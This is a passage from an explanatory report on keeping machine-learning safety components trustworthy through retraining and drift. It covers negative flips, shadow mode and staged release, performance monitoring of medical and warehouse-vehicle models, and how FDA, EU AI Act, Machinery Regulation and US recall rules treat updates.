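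For two networks of the same kind trained on ImageNet, the penalty reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 percent. The result depended on the balance of weights. With an extra weight of 20, the negative flip rate was 6.94 percent, which is worse than with no penalty. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version reduced the rate to 1.70 percent, but running 16 networks requires far more computing than most vehicles could provide.

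Reducing negative flips sacrificed much more accuracy when the new network had more room for improvement over the old one. In a test with a larger network and more training data, ordinary training reduced the error rate to 23.81 percent, with 3.56 percent negative flips. One version of focal distillation cut the flips to 2.34 percent, but its error rate was 28.56 percent. Compared with ordinary training, it produced about 1.2 fewer negative flips per hundred images but nearly five more errors overall. For a safety component, that would be a worse result unless the flips were far more dangerous than the other errors.

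Other methods involve a similar trade-off. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method that protects the margins of classes a network has already learned when developers add new ones, but notes that the basic adjustment may make the network worse at learning the new classes. *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions an approach by Schumann and colleagues that mixes the old and new weights to reduce negative flips while keeping much of the improvement.

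Focal distillation can also preserve a shortcut that may lie behind the old network's correct answers. If the approved detector recognised workers by their yellow vests, penalising the new detector for departing from those correct answers could encourage it to rely on vests too.

### Silent parallel running and staged release

In silent parallel running, often called shadow mode, the new version processes the same camera images as the approved version but does not control the vehicle. The supplier records every disagreement between the two and has people review it. Suppose 200 vehicles each meet 500 people a day, and the new version misses one in 10,000 of the people the approved version detects. The fleet would record about ten such disagreements a day. This adds no danger to the workers if running the new version doesn't slow the approved one down.

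If both versions miss the same person, there is no disagreement to review. The method also tests the new version only in situations that the old version's driving produces. If the new version would have braked a second later, the next images would have shown the person closer, but the old version has already slowed the vehicle, so the new version never receives those images. Developers need a simulator or a closed test track to find out what would have happened.

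In a staged release, the new version controls a few vehicles before it controls the rest. This tests the consequences of its actions, but it exposes real people to them and usually produces little data. If ten vehicles run the new version and meet 5,000 people a day, a defect that affects one person in 50,000 has about a one in four chance of not occurring in the first two weeks. In the whole fleet, it would occur about twice a day. The number of encounters needed before each expansion depends on the failure rate the supplier wants to rule out, and is calculated as for any other test.

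The school-bus release suggests that this check can easily miss a rare situation. Nearly four weeks passed between the date of the August release and its broad deployment in mid-September, but Waymo's first known event came only after that deployment. The cars that had the software earlier may have met too few stopped school buses, or nobody may have noticed what they did. The supplier should therefore expand a release only after the vehicles have met enough of the important situations, however long that takes.

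Staged release limits harm only if the supplier can detect a problem and return to the old version quickly. The supplier must therefore keep the complete old configuration, including the preprocessing and thresholds, since old weights with new thresholds would be another untested combination. Even restoring the complete configuration would create an unvalidated system if the supplier has replaced the vehicle's cameras since the update.

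## A fixed model in changing conditions

A supplier can avoid negative flips by never updating the detector. The weights, preprocessing and threshold then stay the same, so an identical image always gets the same score. The error rate can still rise, because it depends on which images the detector receives. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of people in yellow uniforms and 5 percent of people in dark ones. If nine in ten warehouse workers wear yellow and the rest wear dark uniforms, it misses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 percent of them. If they all change to dark uniforms, it misses 5 percent.

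This is performance drift, which engineers can distinguish from behaviour drift by replaying stored images through the software in service. If the scores differ from those recorded at approval, the software or the processor has changed. If the scores match but the vehicles now miss more people, the cause is in the camera or the surroundings.

### Whether the validated system still exists

The software and hardware stay the same when the uniforms change from yellow to dark, but the validated version also includes the operational design domain. Whether the vehicle is still running that version therefore depends on how the developers worded the domain. If they wrote "adults on foot", the domain still covers people in dark uniforms, and the vehicle is still running the validated version. If they wrote "adults on foot in yellow uniforms", it stopped running that version on the day the uniforms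 changed.

The narrower wording is safer because a site manager can check for breaches. But developers can write it only if they know that clothing affects the detector. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurements change. A claim of validation can meet this objection if it specifies a place and a period.

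### What changes around a model

Some changes bring new kinds of input, such as the first silver suit in the aisles, while others change how the input relates to the right answer. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model of heart disease risk whose predictions became less accurate over the years, probably because more people were taking statins, which lower the risk.

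Sensors age, and owners replace them. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covered 498 breast X-ray machines in the UK and found that each of the seven machine models was running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. It also describes an AI reader that began recalling several times as many women after an upgrade changed the sharpness of the images, though people could hardly see the difference. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system encountered a distribution shift when it went live at 12 sites and needed a new threshold.

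Changes to upstream software can have the same effect. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy suddenly fell when the hospital switched to a record system that stored the same measurements slightly differently. When US hospitals adopted a new set of diagnostic codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20 percent, though patients' health had not changed.

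The warehouse camera is part of the validated version, so replacing it counts as a change to the system. A hospital's X-ray machine or record software usually comes from another company, and the model's supplier may never hear of an upgrade. Replaying stored images would not reveal a change in either case, because those images bypass the new equipment.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US health-records company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients' risk of it and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The hospitals' combined number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363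 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

Wong and colleagues think cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share. Cancelled operations alone cannot explain it, because even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients is only 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from patients whose risk the model overestimated.

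The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, attribute the decision to spurious alerts in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. COVID-19 had made fever a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis. However, the 24-hospital study counted alerts without measuring their accuracy, so it cannot establish how many were wrong. Switching the alerts off may have been right anyway, because even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward.

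A hospital's own settings also affect how well a model performs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated the common practice of muting repeat alerts. With muting, the AUC of the model's second version fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered.

### How fast models age

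Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets. For each of the 128 model-dataset combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training the model on a year of data and testing it some time later. Performance deteriorated in 91 percent of the combinations. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On the same data, a neural network deteriorated while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

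*High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading the 91 percent as the share of medical tools that will deteriorate. Of the study's 32 datasets, 26 concerned flight delays or share prices, which supports that warning. The study is better evidence that changes in the data alone do not predict when a model will fail, because some models kept working despite large changes and others failed without any obvious change.

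Medical studies have found slower declines. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that four models got gradually worse over two and a half years and 1.83 million records, most noticeably at one year. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The study measured AUC and calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

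| Model's task | AUC before use | AUC after first six months | Slope before use | Slope after first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

When the sepsis model predicted a 50 percent risk, the actual risk was eventually about 40 percent. In the first six months, its AUC hardly changed, at 0.79, but its calibration slope fell to 0.86, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have noticed the problem late. The loss of calibration correlated much more strongly with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics. These correlations come from one organisation, but they suggest an easy early warning, since a hospital can count missing inputs immediately.

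### Comparing inputs

Monitoring usually starts with the inputs, because they are available immediately. The developers choose a reference period, such as the month of the validation test, and record a few measurements for each image, including brightness, sharpness and the detector's scores. Every two weeks they compare the new distributions with those from the reference period and investigate any large difference.

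*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case where this method worked. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used a model with 48 inputs to predict hospital admissions. In March 2023 its laboratories began using a new kit to measure an enzyme called LDH, and by the middle of the year the monitor had flagged the changed values. However, monitoring so many inputs risks false alarms. Testing 48 stable inputs separately at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms per round.

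The comparison also needs a lot of data. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) raised the proportion of men in sets of chest X-rays. Their test detected a 40 percent increase with 4,000 images, but none of the increases they tried with 500. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 images.

A real change in the inputs often leaves the error rate unchanged. Kore and colleagues detected the arrival of COVID-19 in X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, but the average AUC of a model that identified 14 conditions stayed fairly stable. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* explains that a network's internal numbers can change in ways that don't affect the output of its final layer. Repainting the warehouse walls changes every image, but the detector may give people the same scores as before. New lamps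 might lower a worker's score from 0.9 to 0.8, which is still far above the threshold of 0.5. If more people walk and fewer stand still, the miss rate stays the same as long as the detector misses both equally often.

The changes that matter are hard to predict. Finlayson and colleagues listed a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, among the likely causes of trouble. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, examined that upgrade at two Toronto hospitals and found no shift in the outputs of a model that predicts deaths. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

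Input monitoring can also miss a harmful change. Brake wear, for example, makes the predicted stopping distances too short without changing the recorded speeds.

### Counting errors

Developers need the right answers to measure the error rate directly. Hospitals in Kopanitsa's study waited 3 to 14 days to learn whether a patient had sepsis, and 2 to 8 weeks for some diagnoses. In the warehouse, reviewers can't get the answer from the vehicle's own log, so they have to find people in other footage, such as from ceiling cameras, and check whether the vehicle detected them.

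A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps distinguish a real rise in misses from chance. It plots the number of misses each week against a limit set three standard deviations above the expected number. Other rules look for patterns below the limit, such as nine points in a row above the average or six successive increases. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied adapted versions of these rules to software that outlines organs before radiotherapy, and the rules flagged a lasting shift in its outlines of the upper arm bone.

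Suppose ten vehicles meet 35,000 people a week, and reviewers check 100 of these encounters at random. At the approved miss rate of 1 percent, they expect one miss a week, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1. The limit, three standard deviations above the expected count, is just under 4, so four misses trigger an alarm. Chance alone will trigger one in about 1.8 percent of weeks, or roughly once a year.

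If the miss rate doubles to 2 percent, the chance of four or more misses in a week rises to only 14 percent. The alarm then takes about seven weeks on average to go off, and there is a one in ten chance that it takes more than 15. In seven weeks the vehicles miss about 2,500 more people than they would have at the old rate. Checking 1,000 encounters a week would shorten the average wait to about two weeks.

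The method hardly works for a rarer error. If the miss rate doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, reviewers who check 100 people a week will wait about a year, on average, for their first miss, and a single miss cannot establish that the rate has doubled. The developers can improve the odds of finding misses by checking more of the encounters they consider dangerous, as in accelerated testing, but a new danger may arise in encounters they consider safe.

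### When a prediction changes the outcome

Error counts can mislead when people act on a model's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk, so 40 would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. Doctors see the prediction, treat all 100 and halve the risk, so only 20 do. The model now appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although it was right about the risk without extra treatment.

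Retraining on these records would teach the model that such patients have a 20 percent risk. If doctors treat only patients above 30 percent, they would stop treating this group, and the rate of low blood pressure would return to 40 in 100. The sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study also came to overestimate high risks while its alerts were reaching staff. Successful treatment could explain this, but the published figures do not show whether it does.

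Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though they benefit from it most. Suppose that when everyone is treated, 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive and 40 percent of those with fast-growing ones. Without treatment, only 25 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive. If the groups are the same size, withholding treatment from the fast-growing group raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.68, because more of the patients it rated as worse die.

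Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such cases can arise even in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. They also proved that if a model in this setting is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes and is useless for choosing treatments. Stable calibration during monitoring therefore does not always mean that a model is helping.

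*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) recommends first deciding which causal effect to monitor, since average performance may be the wrong target. As Balcarcel and colleagues suggest, a hospital could randomly assign some wards to use the model and compare them with the rest. The same problem affects a component that predicts collisions, since a vehicle that brakes in time prevents the predicted collision. It affects the person detector less, because braking does not change whether someone was in the image.

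### Leaving the model alone or retraining it

The model's error rate may keep rising if the suppliers leave it unchanged. But retraining it may introduce negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old version handled correctly, and much of the evidence from the old version's service may no longer apply.

There is good evidence that updating a model can help. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York that checked their calibration on the latest 2,000 patients and updated themselves when it was too poor. They stayed calibrated through successive waves and always outperformed their initial versions. Subasri and colleagues also found that, during the pandemic, updating a model after a detected shift worked better than leaving it alone. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* gives the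 gain in their study as 0.44 in AUC, which is hard to believe. With a gain that large, the fixed model would have scored at most 0.56 even if the updated one had been perfect, but the study's scores for several groups of diagnoses ranged from 0.75 to 0.87.

Keeping an old model also has a drawback when a better one exists. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of Epic's model at four US health systems. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version did better at every site. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original. But the new version's threshold for catching 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different result.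 AUC also does not show how many patients only the old version would have caught.

Updating a model can do harm if the cause of a change is misdiagnosed. Suppose the warehouse vehicles start braking twice as often. If the cause is glare from new lamps, raising the threshold might be reasonable. If twice as many people are in the aisles because it is the busy season, raising the threshold to restore the old number of stops would make the vehicles miss people. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites evidence of a similar error in medical imaging, where confusing a change in the images with a change in disease prevalence made calibration worse.

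It therefore makes sense to find the cause before retraining, as *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends, and sometimes the network doesn't need to change. The intensive-care model worked across both record systems after researchers changed how they prepared its inputs. The warehouse could restore the vehicle's test conditions by cleaning a lens, bringing back the old lighting or returning to yellow uniforms. When nobody can reverse the change, as with a new disease, the supplier has to retrain or withdraw the model. The developers should set the miss rates that trigger an investigation or a stop before the vehicle enters service, because a site manager under pressure to ship orders will find reasons to wait for more data.

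## Rules for changing an approved system

When a supplier retrains a detector, someone has to decide whether the old approval still covers it. If the validated version is defined as one exact configuration, changing any weight creates a new system. Regulators rarely use such a strict definition, because correcting a typo on the vehicle's display would then require a new approval. Under most rules, the approval stands if the maker planned the change in advance, or if the change doesn't affect the system's purpose or level of risk.

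Suppose the supplier tests the old and retrained versions of the warehouse detector on the same 10,000 people:

| | Old version misses | New version misses | Errors corrected | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 crouching people | 25 (5.0%) | 45 (9.0%) | 10 | 30 |
| 9,500 others | 125 (1.3%) | 75 (0.8%) | 70 | 20 |
| All 10,000 | 150 (1.5%) | 120 (1.2%) | 80 | 50 |

The average has improved, but the miss rate for crouching people has nearly doubled. By McNemar's test, both changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

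### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get certain future changes approved together with the device. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact.

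*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker can then release each change the plan covers without a new marketing application. Makers can use these plans on all the main routes to the US market: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, and De Novo classification for new, lower-risk types of device. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission.

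If these rules applied to the warehouse vehicle, the supplier might plan to retrain the same network up to four times a year, using images from the same model of camera. The methods would specify who labels the images, which test set stays out of training, what limits a new version must meet, and how many vehicles receive it first. The impact assessment would mention that retraining can make the detector worse at recognising some postures and explain how the tests would reveal this.

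Whether the supplier could release the retrained detector would depend on the limits in the plan. With a single limit of 1.5 percent on the overall miss rate, the supplier could release it immediately. If the plan also had a limit of 6 percent for crouching people, the supplier would have to improve the new version or submit a new application. Setting limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result later, but it only helps the groups of people that the limits cover.

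A plan can also permit a slow decline. If it allows each update to raise the miss rate for crouching people by half a percentage point over the previous version, ten updates could take the rate from 5 to 10 percent without breaking the rule. The supplier should therefore compare each new version with the originally approved one as well as with the previous one.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

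Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a later change is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

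The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service: changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented do not count as substantial. It is doubtful whether this exception covers a detector that stays fixed in service while the supplier retrains it in a laboratory. That may not matter much, because the general definition of a substantial change already excludes planned changes. Schnurr reads the exception as also requiring changes to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

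It is hard to decide when unplanned retraining has "affected" compliance. Schnurr gives the example of retraining that changes a system's accuracy for different subgroups, which fits the warehouse detector well. But Schnurr finds a similar case unclear, where a company retrains a hiring program on the latest twelve months of applications and its performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. A rise from 5 to 9 percent is hard to call slight, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines, and Schnurr suggests that they include examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

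When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, lets manufacturers skip tests of anything the modification does not affect. This saves a lot of work when an engineer replaces a warning lamp, but much less when a supplier retrains a network, because nobody can say before testing which of the network's abilities have stayed the same.

Customers can make substantial modifications too. If a site manager raises the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 and that change counts as substantial, the warehouse company legally becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

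Providers also have some control over how often they are reassessed, because a broader initial assessment covers more later changes. Schnurr describes how this could go wrong in a hospital that uses two programs. One rates patients' risk before surgery, and the other uses those ratings to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings no longer mean what they did when the alarm program was validated, so that program may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither program has been substantially modified, so neither needs a new assessment.

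The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the definition and the exception unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards.

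Suppliers have a reason to leave old models unchanged, because a significant redesign would end the exemption even if it made the product safer. Without such a redesign, a supplier that sells the first unit of a model in July 2028 can keep selling that model under the exemption for years.

### Machinery after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the main part of this system. Only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply directly to AI in machines, and they don't include the one that requires reassessment after a substantial modification. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and these must also reflect the Act's rules on quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

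That list also omits the reassessment rule. But the Act's article on quality management requires procedures for managing modifications, so the Commission could introduce some control of updates through that article. As EUROGIP notes, the effect of the new approach depends on what the Commission writes.

The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists three criteria, and a change must meet all of them. First, the change must be made physically or digitally after the machine has entered use, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. Second, it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. Third, the new hazard or increased risk must require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable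 or strong enough.

This definition was clearly written for guards and brackets, and it fits a retrained network badly. If the supplier planned the retraining, the change is not substantial, even if it increases the risk to crouching workers. If the retraining was unplanned, the risk has risen for crouching people and fallen for everyone else, and the definition doesn't specify which of these counts. Even if the risk to crouching people counts, the change is substantial only if that risk requires something like a laser scanner connected to the brakes. A supplier could argue that a 9 percent miss rate is undesirable but does not require such a device.

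The Regulation is more helpful for finding out which software a machine is running. Launer and Karrasch (2026), two lawyers at the firm Osborne Clarke, write in their presentation *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that control systems must keep a tracing log for at least five years. The log must include the versions of safety software installed after sale, so an investigator could establish which detector a vehicle was using on the day of an accident.

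### Are frozen models "self-evolving"?

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine, the outside body will have to assess only that system, not the whole machine. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and lawyers and testing companies disagree about whether the term includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

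Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks that a system's behaviour counts as evolving even if it evolved only during training, because the risk comes from how the system learned, not when. A pre-trained network that looks for anomalies in a factory would therefore need outside assessment even if its weights never change again. Intertek sells such assessments, so it would benefit from this reading.

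Launer and Karrasch take the opposite view, excluding systems that no longer develop after training. *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a presentation published by the Austrian industry association Metalltechnische Industrie, also excludes them, citing recital 55 of the Regulation. Recitals explain a law's purpose and can guide a court, but they are not binding. Machine makers also have an interest in the narrow reading, which spares them the cost of outside assessment.

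The wording favours the narrow reading, because "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches" if every trained network were self-evolving. The safety argument favours Intertek's reading, because a detector that has never seen a silver suit is untested on it whether the detector is frozen or still learning. DGUV Forum (2025), the journal of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that AI systems are essentially deterministic, but that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for them because tiny changes in conditions can sometimes greatly affect their decisions.

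The answer affects not only the cost of an assessment but also whether the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the Omnibus, give an example of a safety component that is almost exactly the warehouse detector, a vision system that detects people near a robot and triggers a safe stop. But a safety component is high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product has to undergo third-party assessment, and the requirements due in 2028 will cover only high-risk AI. If a frozen detector built into the manufacturer's own vehicle isn't self-evolving, it could be exempt from both the outside assessment and the new requirements.

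A detector sold separately is less likely to avoid outside assessment, because the Regulation also lists protective devices that detect people. Their makers can avoid that assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no such standards yet dealt with AI.

Frequent updates make the narrow reading harder to defend. If the supplier sends new weights to every vehicle each month, each version is frozen while it runs, but over a year the detector's behaviour may change as much as that of a system that learns in service. Engineers test and release each version, so the detector arguably does not evolve by itself. This supports the narrow reading only if the tests are good, and the definition of a substantial modification does little to ensure that they are.

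There was no official answer by mid-November 2026. The Commission published four chapters of its guide to the Regulation that autumn, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The group of editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide will not be legally binding, so only a court can finally settle the dispute. A manufacturer designing a vehicle for sale in 2027 would be wise to plan for outside assessment, because arranging it late could delay the sale by months.

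### Aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its concept paper on the subject in June 2026. In a summary for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists configuration control and performance monitoring among the evidence it expects, and wants the assurance effort to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance and data drift in service. The summary gives no threshold at which an update becomes a new system.

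The AI Act affects aviation only indirectly. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes various aviation rules on AI safety components. An aircraft maker will therefore find the rules for updates in aviation law.

The specification ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. It complements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. A broader technical specification for AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still a draft.

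A carmaker may control changes to a component less strictly if its engineers did not regard it as safety-relevant. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned component helps judge whether the road is suitable. Because the driver stays responsible, the ISO 26262 analysis gave the lowest rating to the hazard of the system being switched on wrongly. That rating requires only ordinary quality management, but the ISO 21448 analysis found that the same hazard could cause severe injuries. A company that reserved regression tests for components with higher ratings could retrain this one without checking for negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

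### Recalls for over-the-air updates

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and can send out ordinary software updates without federal approval. The main federal control comes afterwards, when a company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and carry out a recall. For modern cars, a recall often means another over-the-air update, so the car may never be taken off the road.

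This arrangement lets a company correct a dangerous fault quickly and leaves a public record of the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy. But it applies only after someone has recognised a defect. The software release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall needed no federal approval, and Waymo made a public filing only when it corrected the fault. The record can also be incomplete, as when Waymo left the cause blank in its construction-zone filing.

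NHTSA does not have to confirm that a remedy works before the company installs it. For example, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the company installed its construction-zone remedy. A regulator that approves plans has a chance to find such failures before they happen, instead of relying on recalls and learning from the failures afterward.

### The retrained detector under each set of rules

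Applied to the warehouse detector, the rules lead to quite different results, although only the Machinery Regulation would govern the vehicle directly:

| Rules | If the maker planned the retraining | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for medical devices | Release if the new version meets the approved plan's limits | New application if the change is significant |
| AI Act, for regulated products other than machinery that it covers in full, from August 2028 | No new assessment if the result stays within what the first assessment covered | New assessment if compliance is affected, which is likely here |
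| Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Not a substantial modification | New assessment only if the added risk requires new protective measures |
| US federal rules for road vehicles | No approval | No approval, but a recall if a safety defect emerges |

The FDA's approach protects crouching workers best, as long as the plan has a limit for them. Under the Machinery Regulation, the supplier could probably release the new version either way, unless an outside body had assessed the detector and its certificate required the supplier to report the change.

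### Freezing, planned changes and continuous updating

These rules don't determine whether the supplier should release the new version. If the supplier's 200 vehicles each meet 500 people a day, and 2 percent of those people are crouching, the old version misses about 100 crouching people and 1,290 others a day. The new version misses about 180 crouching people and 774 others.

With the old version frozen, every hour in service adds evidence about the same system, workers can learn how the vehicle behaves, and there are no negative flips to worry about. Freezing makes most sense where the owner can keep surroundings such as the lamps and uniforms the same. In this example, it avoids 80 misses a day among crouching people but leads to 516 more among everyone else. If all misses were equally dangerous, freezing would be the wrong decision.

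Missing a crouching person may be more dangerous than missing someone else, because a crouching person cannot step aside quickly and the vehicle may strike their head instead of their legs. If it is more than about six and a half times as dangerous, the new version does more harm overall. Another objection, which the totals don't reflect, is that the extra risk falls every day on the same few people who restock the low shelves.

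Supporters of continuous updating can point out that delaying the new version for a three-month review would mean about 46,000 more misses among people who aren't crouching. Continuous updating also lets the supplier respond within days when uniforms change or a defect appears. In New York, self-updating COVID-19 models did better than their original versions. If monitoring finds a problem, the supplier can restore the previous version.

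However, monitoring would be slow to find this problem. The overall miss rate would fall from about 1.4 to 0.95 percent, so a chart of the average would show only an improvement. If reviewers check 1,000 encounters a week, they will see about 20 crouching people. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the miss rate for crouching people has risen from 5 to 9 percent, they need to see about 220, which takes 11 weeks. By then the vehicles would have missed about 6,000 more crouching people than with the previous version, and a supplier that updates every four weeks would already have replaced the new version twice.

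A bounded plan that included the 6 percent limit would stop the new version before release. The supplier could still keep the improvement by retraining with added pictures of crouching people, or by running both versions and braking when either detects someone. In the test, both versions missed the same 15 crouching people and 55 others, so together they would miss 3 percent of crouching people and 0.6 percent of everyone else. Running both would need more computing power and cause more needless stops, and the plan would have to allow that change too.

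If nobody had thought of crouching people when writing the plan, the new version would pass, just as it would under continuous updating. A plan should therefore require people to look at every dangerous negative flip before release, even when the new version meets all the limits. This test has only 50, and a reviewer who saw that 30 of them show someone crouching would recognise the problem even without a limit for crouching people.
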